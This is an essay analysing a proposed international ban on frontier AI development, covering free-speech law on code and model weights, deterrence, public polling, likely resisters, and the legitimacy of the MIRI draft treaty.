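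Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third Circuit contradicted *Junger* by considering what code does when deciding whether it is speech. The petition argues that courts should consider this only afterwards, when weighing the government's reasons. New Jersey filed its reply on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), and the justices have not yet said whether they will hear the case. The company screens out unlicensed customers in New Jersey but distributes the files elsewhere in the United States, and people have downloaded them millions of times.

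### When scientists police one another

People who worked on encryption and gun files organised against the restrictions on them. By contrast, most scientists working on heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA a child will pass on, wanted limits. When He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, researchers at an international summit in Hong Kong condemned him almost at once. His university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and convicted two colleagues. China then changed its criminal law, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

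In 2019 a group of prominent scientists, including some who had developed the editing technique, called for a worldwide moratorium on such births. The organisers of the next summit, in 2023, declared the practice "unacceptable at this time". Researchers have continued to edit embryos in the laboratory without implanting them. By the end of 2025 the only other confirmed edited baby was a third child from He's experiment, born in 2019. He left prison in 2022 and went back to research, saying he would not start another pregnancy.

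These norms have weaknesses. Several American scientists knew about He's plans, but none warned the public. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to develop embryo editing for eventual use. Demand has also been low, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. The lack of further births is therefore weak evidence that prison or professional disapproval would deter people from something as profitable as frontier AI.

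Scientists have also kept dangerous findings secret without a law requiring it. Mark and Scher describe how in 1940 physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, withheld the discovery that graphite works well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists also tested graphite, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Szilard's colleagues were a small community with a common enemy, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies in rival countries, and many think publishing makes AI safer.

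### What American law allows

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. The lower courts broadly agree that code can be protected expression and that the government may still regulate what the code does. The government needs a stronger justification for some kinds of restriction than for others. The AI examples below follow Mark and Scher's analysis, and no court has tested them.

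| Kind of restriction | What the government must show | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| On conduct that is not speech | A reasonable purpose, in most cases | A limit on owning AI chips |
| On what code does, whatever idea it expresses | An important interest and a rule closely related to it | A safety test for dangerous behaviour |
| On speech because of its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule | A rule against models giving instructions for biological weapons |
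| A licence needed before publication | Clear standards, a prompt decision and review by a court | Approval before a company releases a model |
| A ban on publication | "Direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm | An order not to publish a training method |

A ban would be most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge where it restricts publishing research. Proposals such as the MIRI draft would forbid some research and keep accidental discoveries secret, much as the born-secret doctrine does for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher, one of whom also helped to write the MIRI draft, think courts would treat a scheme for classifying AI research as a ban on publication. The judge in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, thought that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI and that speculative risks might not be enough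 to justify such a ban. Signing a treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. The government has more freedom to restrict its own employees and contractors, who can sign away the right to publish.

**Publishing model weights.** No court has decided whether weights, a model's trained parameters, are speech. Mark and Scher think probably not, because people do not exchange ideas by reading them. They compare weights to object code. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code because nobody had presented evidence about how people use it, although Mark and Scher write that the court declined to protect it. The judges in *Corley* protected object code when programmers share it with each other. The Third Circuit's test probably favours the government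 when a company releases weights for people to run, but less so when researchers share them for study.

Commentators disagree too. Civil-liberties groups, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the Commerce Department that export controls on published weights might violate the First Amendment. In response, an article in Lawfare argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped fight the encryption rules, makes an argument similar to that of the civil-liberties groups. It says that code is still speech and that controls on language models would deprive the public without making anyone safer. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) is entirely about whether the Constitution protects weights.

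The government has so far avoided a test case. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending export controls to some model weights, but it exempted weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration began to withdraw the rule in May. *The Open Weight Paradox* attributes the exemption partly to free-speech law, but it overstates the case in saying that courts have consistently applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test for restrictions on content. The judges in *Corley* applied a weaker test, and the judges in *Junger* pointed to the same weaker test but left the lower court to apply it.

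**Running a training job.** A limit on large training runs is the restriction most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment doesn't cover hardware at all, and a training run is mostly a machine doing arithmetic. A developer could reply that language models produce text and that the government may not stifle speech by restricting the tools for making it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, whereas a training threshold would apply whatever the model was for, including predicting the weather.

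### How far the comparison with AI holds

The encryption dispute is a good guide to what would happen if governments tried to suppress published AI research. A new training method could spread as PGP did, on paper if necessary. Model weights are too large to print, since a terabyte would fill roughly 300 million pages, but they are just as hard to withdraw once people have downloaded them.

The comparison fails for training new frontier models. Anyone who downloaded PGP could use it, but someone who downloads the recipe for a frontier model still needs thousands of specialised chips and the electricity to run them. In this respect AI is closer to the hydrogen bomb, whose basic design has been public since 1979. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling materials and factories, and an AI ban could similarly control chips as long as training needs so many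 of them.

Another weakness of the encryption controls was that they bound American companies while foreign ones sold the same products, so American companies could cite lost sales as a reason for repeal. A treaty might avoid this problem if the main AI powers all joined, because companies would have fewer foreign rivals to cite. But AI companies would have much more money at stake than the software companies of the 1990s did, and they could lobby several governments at once.

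## Who would refuse an AI ban, and would their refusal defeat it?

The people best placed to break an AI ban are the few thousand who build frontier models and the companies and investors who pay them. Other people could refuse in smaller ways, such as by keeping a forbidden model on a laptop or, as jurors, by acquitting someone who had trained one. Whether they would refuse depends partly on why people obey laws.

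### Why people obey laws

In the simplest form of deterrence theory, a person breaks a law when the benefit is greater than p × S, where p is the probability of punishment and S is its severity. The economist Gary Becker set out the modern version of the theory in 1968.

The Sanders bill has a maximum sentence of 20 years. Suppose an engineer with a small hidden cluster thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of serving all of it. Her expected sentence is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A two-year sentence with a 50 per cent chance of conviction would come to a full year, five times as much. The difference grows if she gives each year in prison 10 per cent less weight than the year before. The long sentence then comes to about one month and the short one to more than ten.

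Few people calculate like this, and someone with a family and a career might not accept even a 1 per cent risk of prison. But research on deterrence mostly supports the example. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. The 20-year penalty would therefore strongly deter a company that needs 29,000 chips and can hardly hide them, but it would have much less effect on a group that needs 100.

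Deterrence does not explain why people obey laws that nobody is enforcing. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), by the psychologist Tom Tyler, draws on telephone interviews with 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and second interviews with 804 of them a year later. Interviewers asked residents how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and how likely the police were to catch people who did. They also asked whether residents thought each offence was wrong, felt obliged to obey the law, and supported the police and courts.

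People who regarded the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler adjusted for their fear of punishment, their friends' disapproval and their own moral views. Moral views predicted behaviour best, and fear of punishment predicted it poorly. Among people who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment increased the authorities' perceived legitimacy more than a favourable result did. People mostly took fair treatment to mean that officials had listened to them, been neutral and shown respect.

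Tyler relied on what people admitted to a stranger on the telephone, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. Nagin and Cody Telep, in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), found little evidence that making officials fairer causes people to obey more. In Ghana, the criminologist Justice Tankebe found that people's willingness to help the police depended more on whether they thought the police were effective than on whether they thought them fair. Tyler's survey also covered offences such as littering and speeding, which offer none of the profit that developing frontier AI could.

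The political scientist Margaret Levi adds that people consider what others are doing. Her book *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) describes "quasi-voluntary compliance", in which people pay taxes willingly if they trust the government to keep its promises and expect others to pay too. Punishing cheats reassures everyone else that they are not fools for paying. Her account fits AI companies well, because a company willing to stop if its rivals stopped might refuse if it suspected one of them of training in secret.

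### What the public thinks of a ban

Most available polls are American, and the results depend heavily on which alternatives the pollster offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that argues for AI oversight, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two policies at a time. One policy was a ban that would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than today's, until research proved such systems safe. According to the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but they preferred compulsory safety measures to the ban by 66 per cent to 21. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a wish for prohibition.

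Support is higher when pollsters ask about a pause or ban on its own. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a survey from the summer of 2025, found that 67 per cent favoured pausing AI that can "outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place, and 16 per cent opposed it. A Data for Progress poll released on 9 September 2026 found 68 per cent for the Sanders bill and 25 per cent against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, which does not give the poll's exact wording. A Politico poll a few days later found only 48 per cent for a pause and 31 per cent for continuing, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

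Many more Americans want AI to slow down than want it to stop. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent of respondents said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)). But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the United States had to keep up with China.

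Opposition is stronger when the question is about superintelligence. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. It described "Superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sixty-four per cent thought that it should be developed only after it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, or never, including 30 per cent who said never. In September 2026 the same firm asked 1,000 registered voters a different question, and 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026).

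None of the pollsters asked whether people would obey a ban, report a neighbour or convict a defendant. In the 2025 survey, 67 per cent of respondents expected someone to develop superhuman AI, while 23 per cent expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. If Levi is right that people are less willing to make sacrifices for a rule they expect others to break, the majority's expectation could weaken a ban.

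### Companies and investors

A frontier company has the chips, staff and money to break a ban, but it is the easiest violator to find. It would probably first resist legally, by lobbying against the ban, challenging it in court, or moving work to a country that had not joined. Investors could pay for all of this. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million in commitments.

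A company's intentions are hard to infer from its politics. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates in the 2026 midterms, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Yet in September he agreed with Dario Amodei and Sam Altman that it was time to pace AI development, The Blaze reported. Musk has many political interests besides AI, so his spending may not reflect his views on it. Pacing would let his company continue, and none of the three men has endorsed a ban.

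Companies would also have reasons to comply. The MIRI draft would let them keep running and selling their existing models, and they would no longer have to spend billions on training the next one. Their executives would risk prison by refusing. But a company might no longer find these terms attractive if a foreign competitor released a better model.

### Employees

An engineer who objected to a ban could take her knowledge to a secret project, but she would still need someone else's chips. An engineer who supported the ban could refuse to join the project or report it without needing any equipment.

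On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not call for a ban or an immediate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

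The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier*. It includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed by name, but 267 people, almost a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. If so many people hid their names on a moderate letter signed by senior executives, fewer would probably come forward to accuse an employer of a crime.

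Far fewer have gone further and endorsed the Sanders bill. One who did, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, also signed the July letter and said that a ban on superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future", the Los Angeles Times reported. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who also signed the letter, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams. He still works at Anthropic. Many researchers with similar fears stay in their jobs because they think they can make the technology safer, so fear of AI doesn't reliably predict who would leave.

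Some evidence suggests that other AI workers would oppose a ban. In the Bryson Gillette survey of 2025, 52 per cent of those who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group it listed. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The survey sampled 2,000 adults, so it cannot have included many AI workers, and those it did include may not have worked at frontier companies.

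Employees can also make it easier for one another to refuse. When Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter on military uses of AI, they accused the government of dividing the companies by making each fear that a rival would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Levi's point about expectations therefore applies to resistance too. Engineers could use a similar letter to organise against a secret project or against the ban itself.

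### Academics and users of open-weight models

Academic researchers could publish forbidden methods, work on them privately or move abroad, and many discoveries would require little hardware. The best evidence of their attitudes is now three years old. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, some of whom worked in industry. Asked what speed of progress would make them most optimistic about the future, about 35 per cent chose slower, 38 per cent chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. The respondents were less united than the gene-editing scientists who condemned He Jiankui.

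Users of open-weight models already have what they need to resist a ban. They can keep their copies, share them and, with a few chips, train them further. They would probably oppose a ban, though their views are hard to measure, and they have some powerful allies. In the summer of 2026 an open letter defended open-weight models as part of a long tradition of improving existing technology. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had not signed it, although the company said that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

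The number of users who refused to comply would depend on what the law required. The MIRI draft would let people keep running existing models, so most users would have nothing to disobey. If courts applied the Sanders bill's ban on possession to popular open-weight models, a great many people could become offenders without changing their habits, and the government would face an enforcement problem something like that of alcohol prohibition.

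### Local and national governments

In April 2025 Montana became the first American state with a "right to compute" law. The law allows the government to restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, has published a version for other states.

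The Montana law applies to the state and its local governments and could not override a federal ban. But the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. Montana could therefore refuse to let its police help enforce the ban, much as many states have stopped enforcing the federal prohibition of cannabis. This would hinder a search for small clusters more than a case against a large data centre, which federal agents could easily handle without state help.

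Other communities might be glad to help. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Totals vary between reports. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted at least 50 measures on ballots in 2026, and that voters favoured limits in 46 of the 47 decided by 4 November.

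These votes are weak evidence of public opinion on an AI ban, because they were mostly about local problems. In Ohio, residents complained about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water use and secretive officials, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points to 61 per cent in about six months, while broader opinions of AI hardly changed. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent preferred banning a local data centre to allowing one with no AI rules, but only 38 per cent preferred a ban to allowing one with safety rules and job protections.

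The measures also would not stop frontier training by themselves. Many set a limit of 25 megawatts, enough to power roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in less than four months. In Ohio, projects that already have permits will largely go ahead.

A national government that refuses has far more chips, money and legal protection than any city. American voters would not clearly push their government toward a treaty, since they split 51 to 49 in May 2026 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act alone, according to Fox News (2026). A government can also refuse after joining by failing to enforce its own law, as a president who disliked an AI ban could do. After the Supreme Court upheld a law in January 2025 that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce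 the law and kept extending the order while the app stayed online for another year.

### How many people would have to refuse?

Supporters of a ban can argue that mass refusal would hardly matter. Anyone could defy alcohol prohibition or the Indian salt laws, but almost nobody can train a frontier model. A million people using a banned model at home would embarrass the government without bringing superintelligence much closer. If the few companies able to train frontier models complied, the ban could achieve its main purpose even if users ignored it.

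Enforcement would still need the cooperation of people outside those companies. A federal jury must be unanimous to convict. If 5 per cent of potential jurors would never convict someone for training a model, a randomly chosen jury of twelve has a 54 per cent chance (0.95^12) of including none of them. If the share is 10 per cent, the chance falls to 28 per cent. Lawyers and judges would try to screen out such jurors, and prosecutors could retry a case after a deadlock. Inspectors would also need engineers who understand training well enough to recognise a disguised run. The people who signed the July letter would be obvious recruits, but if most engineers thought the ban unjust, the government might not find enough engineers willing to help.

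Opponents have a strong reply to the claim that only a few companies matter. A single well-funded refuser might be enough to defeat the ban. Suppose each organisation able to train a forbidden model has a 98 per cent chance of complying and decides independently. With ten such organisations, the chance that all comply is 0.98^10, or 82 per cent. With 100 it is 13 per cent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

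The ten companies' decisions would not really be independent. If each watched the others, as Levi would expect, all ten might comply, or the exposure of one cheat might lead the rest to cheat too. One forbidden training run would not necessarily defeat the ban, either. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be roughly as capable as those already on sale, and a secret project might need much more computing or several new ideas to reach superintelligence. Nobody can say how many violations a ban could survive without knowing how much more would be needed.

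Falling training costs would increase the number of organisations that have to comply. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices. If the computing needed for the same capability fell threefold a year, a group could match that run three years later with about 1,100 chips costing $34 million. If it fell sixfold a year, the group would need about 130 chips costing $4 million. A ban would probably slow that decline, but by an unknown amount.

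Smaller clusters are also harder to detect, so offenders would be less likely to be punished even as more people became able to break the ban. A government could no longer rely on watching a few companies. It would need tips from colleagues and neighbours, help from local police, and juries willing to convict, so enforcement would depend much more on the opinions of people who could never build a frontier model.

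## What would give an international ban legitimate authority?

People may obey a ban because they fear prison, expect others to comply or trust the officials in charge. None of these reasons shows that the officials have normative legitimacy, the right to rule. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) say this right has two parts. Officials must be morally justified in making rules and securing compliance. The people under those rules must also have a reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, that doesn't depend on what they think of each rule. Someone who has promised to follow a club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she finds silly.

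An AI ban would depend heavily on reasons of this kind, because it would bind engineers who are sure their own project is harmless. Philosophers have traced such reasons to consent, democratic authorisation, the help an authority gives people in doing what they already ought to do, and the quality of the institution itself. These accounts lead to different conclusions about the MIRI draft.

### Consent

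John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it. Since few people expressly agree to their government, he also counted tacit consent, which people give merely by living in a country or travelling on its roads. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

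International law relies on the consent of states. The MIRI draft requires a government's consent to join, but not to later amendments, which take effect as soon as the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, agrees to them. Other members may attend a review conference every three years and recommend changes, but the council can ignore their recommendations. Brazil, for example, could therefore be bound by rules it had never accepted. It could leave, but only by giving up its large chip clusters, a condition that Scher and colleagues admit goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they readily found in earlier treaties.

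Joining would not be entirely voluntary either, since members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. Buchanan and Keohane raise the same problem with the World Trade Organization, which a weak state has little choice but to join. They also doubt that a tyranny's consent can make an institution legitimate, because a government with no right to rule its own people has no legitimacy to pass on. People will disagree about whether that description fits China's one-party government, which would hold half the votes on the council.

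### Democratic authorisation

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Authority of Democracy* (2004) that a democratic decision binds the losing side because everyone had an equal say, and that someone who ignores the result treats her own judgement as worth more than her neighbours'. By this reasoning, an American engineer who opposed a ban passed by Congress would still be bound by it. A Kenyan engineer would have a much weaker tie to the people making the rules, even if her own parliament had approved the treaty.

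The United States and China together have about 1.75 billion people, or 21 per cent of the world's population. Only the Americans, about 4 per cent of the world's population, could vote a council member's government out of office in a contested election. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might not be able to join at all because of its disputed status. It could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as Scher and colleagues suggest and as it does for nuclear material, but it would then have no vote on the rules for its most important industry.

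A worldwide vote would not easily solve this. Buchanan and Keohane point out that there is no global public used to debating common problems, and that many of the states that would have to organise such a democracy are undemocratic themselves. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, also discusses Christiano's view that equal votes are unfair when people have unequal stakes. Everyone has a stake in avoiding extinction, but a ban would burden some people far more than others. Lefkowitz notes that voluntary agreements between states are better suited to unequal stakes, because each state can decide whether to enter. A ban loses this advantage if its members also enforce it against outsiders.

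As a compromise, Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it, though a few such states may hold out. A ban that most democracies continued to support could meet this condition. The MIRI draft does not require that support, because the council could keep amending the agreement after most democracies had turned against it.

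### Helping people do what they already have reason to do

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks how anyone could be justified in submitting her will to someone else's. Under his "service conception", an authority is legitimate over a person, whether or not she consents, if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following its instructions than by relying on her own judgement. Getting the answer right must also matter more than deciding for herself, which excludes choices such as whom to marry.

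This account suits a ban well if AI is as dangerous as the drafters believe. A company's chief scientist already has a compelling reason not to help cause a catastrophe, but she can't be sure whether the next model is safe, and competition gives her a motive to assume that it is. The draft's technical body would see the results of monitored training runs from every member country, so it might judge the model's safety better than she can. She may also be willing to stop only if her rivals stop, and she can't arrange that alone.

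This kind of authority can vary from person to person, however. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz gives the example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. A leading AI researcher could claim a similar exemption. Her claim would be weaker against a rule that works by getting everyone to stop at once, because her expertise does not assure her rivals that she will stop too. Authority can also expire. If AI became safe and the council kept the ban, obeying it would no longer help people act on their reasons.

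Raz's critics object that his test leaves out who makes the decision. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test does not capture the conditions under which a democratic authority is legitimate, and Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that good outcomes cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people. On Raz's account, a council of two governments could have authority over billions of people who had no say, provided it judged the danger better than they did. The test also gives little help to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they will disagree about whether the ban passes it.

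### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for people who cannot agree on what justice requires. It has four main parts:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution does not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit.** It provides benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
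- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals.
- **Openness to informed challenge.** Outsiders can get the information they need to criticise its performance, its goals and the people to whom it answers.

An institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the first three conditions, and meets them more fully. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution could fail one or two of them and still be legitimate, if the alternative were bad enough and the institution had the means and the will to improve. Supporters of a ban could argue that this exception applies because the alternative is extinction. But the standard is for institutions that generally do not use coercive force. The MIRI draft would authorise sabotage and bombing, so meeting the standard may not be enough to make the ban legitimate.

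A ban need not violate basic rights, though a strike on a data centre could kill the people working there. Its comparative benefit depends on whether licensing or pacing would reduce the danger almost as much with fewer drawbacks. Integrity is impossible to judge in advance, but Buchanan and Keohane give an example of how it can fail. In the 1990s the UN let Iraq sell oil under supervision to pay for food. Iraq sold $64.2 billion worth, more than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and UN bodies failed to follow their own rules on oversight. The MIRI draft would let officials exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work they considered safe from the training limit. Some of those exemptions could be worth billions of dollars to the companies that received them.

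The draft does worst on openness. The council would appoint and could dismiss the head of the technical body, and would pay its budget. This would make officials accountable only to the most powerful members. Buchanan and Keohane similarly criticise the World Bank for traditionally answering to its largest donors. An AI agency would have good reason to keep some information secret, such as a training method that could help people break the ban. It could still publish its votes, its reasons and the number of inspections. It could also invite comments on new rules before they took effect, as many national regulators do.

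**Ending the ban.** The treaty text has no expiry date and lists no conditions for lifting the restrictions. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest several, including a record of solving safety problems over many years, expert agreement that the methods work, and protection against misuse. They add that world leaders might want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. Either the United States or China could keep the ban in force by refusing to agree that the conditions had been met, perhaps because it feared the other would benefit more.

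The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases has a fairer procedure. Expert panels regularly report on the science, and the parties can then tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. A similar vote on AI limits would give poorer states real influence. But it could let a large group of states lift the ban over American or Chinese objections, which might keep those two from ever joining.

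If the council wrongly found a country guilty of cheating, that country could not appeal to a court and would have no right to compensation. If the United States bombed a data centre by mistake, the victim could complain to the council, but the United States could block any finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, states may take disputes to the International Court of Justice if both sides agree.

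A researcher accused of forbidden work could defend herself in her own country's courts, if they were independent. She could ask the technical body to clarify the rules, but the draft gives her no independent international tribunal. The Security Council's blacklist of people linked to al-Qaeda had a similar gap. In 2009, the Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal, after the European Union's highest court had ruled for a man whose assets the authorities had frozen without explanation.

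### Countries that never agree

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-member state without its consent. The MIRI draft nonetheless authorises its members to act against any country that tries to develop superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, similarly argued in a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion that members should respond to non-members with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. His reason was that no country has an interest in anyone building a technology that could overpower every government.

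Some of these measures need no authority over the country concerned. A state that refuses to sell chips to its neighbour is deciding what to do with its own goods, although trade agreements may limit its freedom to do so. Sabotage and bombing need a much stronger justification.

Supporters of a ban can reply that dangerous development threatens everyone, so stopping it is defence rather than government. This reply has some merit. Someone who stops a neighbour from setting fire to their shared building does not need his consent, but she gains no right to make rules for the building, and her justification depends on being right about the fire. The reply would justify action against a project clearly about to produce an uncontrollable system. It is a much weaker justification for action against a country that trained a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP, since such models are already in use.

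International law can bind a state that has not signed a particular treaty. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes that damaged crops and trees in the United States. It ruled that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury to another by fumes, when there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Many lawyers now accept a general duty to prevent serious harm across borders. Nobody could yet offer evidence that strong about superintelligence, because they would have to offer it before any injury had happened.

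The UN Security Council could also bind countries outside the ban, because every state agrees on joining the UN to carry out the council's decisions. Its Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires every state to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, whatever treaties the state has joined. Any permanent member could veto a similar resolution on AI.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties, which shows that an unequal agreement can win very wide acceptance. It recognises only five nuclear powers, the states that had tested a weapon before 1967. The others promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by all parties to negotiate on disarmament. Many parties complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. India called the treaty discriminatory and never signed. After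 it tested weapons in 1998, several countries imposed sanctions, but nobody attacked it.

| | NPT | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the leading powers | Five may keep their weapons for now | The United States and China accept the same training limits as others |
| Amendments | Need approval by a majority of parties, including the five; bind only states that ratify them | Need only the council's agreement; bind every member |
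| Notice of withdrawal | Three months | Twelve months, with large chip clusters removed or disabled |
| Benefits for other members | A right to peaceful nuclear technology and a duty to share it | Access to chips under supervision, but no duty to share |
| Treatment of non-members | No clause authorising force | Members may use force as a last resort |

The substance of the MIRI bargain is fairer than that of the NPT, since the strongest states would also have to stop developing advanced AI. But those states would have more control over how the bargain changed, and other states would find it harder to leave.

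### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for intrusive prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far mainly through luck. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Millions of people could then have destroyed a city, and some of them would have done it.

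Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from planning serious crimes, no global authority can solve problems that require every state to cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. If individuals could easily make nuclear weapons, governments would have to catch almost every offender in advance for civilisation to survive. Bostrom describes an extreme way to do this, in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones that computers and officials monitor.

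He does not recommend building this system today, and he acknowledges that it could make tyranny worse. But his argument implies that if a black ball of this sort appeared, anyone who opposes mass surveillance in all circumstances would have to accept the destruction of civilisation or explain how else to prevent it.

Critics reply that a world government would carry a catastrophic risk of its own. The economist Robin Hanson responded in 2018 to an early version of the paper that such a government could also destroy civilisation, since its mistakes would affect everyone and no rival would be left to take a different course. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), Bryan Caplan had already argued that a totalitarian world government might last indefinitely, because its subjects would see no freer neighbours living another way. The image of the urn also leaves out that societies choose which research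 to fund and can develop defences before a dangerous invention spreads.

AI is not yet like Bostrom's easy nuclear weapon, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips. As long as that is true, inspectors can monitor data centres and leave homes alone. If a dangerous model could one day be trained on a single graphics card, governments would have to search people's computers or give up on prevention. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and think it would be morally undesirable even if it were. They want to restrict research early partly so that governments can avoid this choice.

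They concede that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk" through centralised hardware and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This comparison is strongest if superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is decades away, people would live under surveillance for a long time before the ban prevented anything. If nobody can control it, the danger is extinction rather than dictatorship, which is a different reason for a ban.

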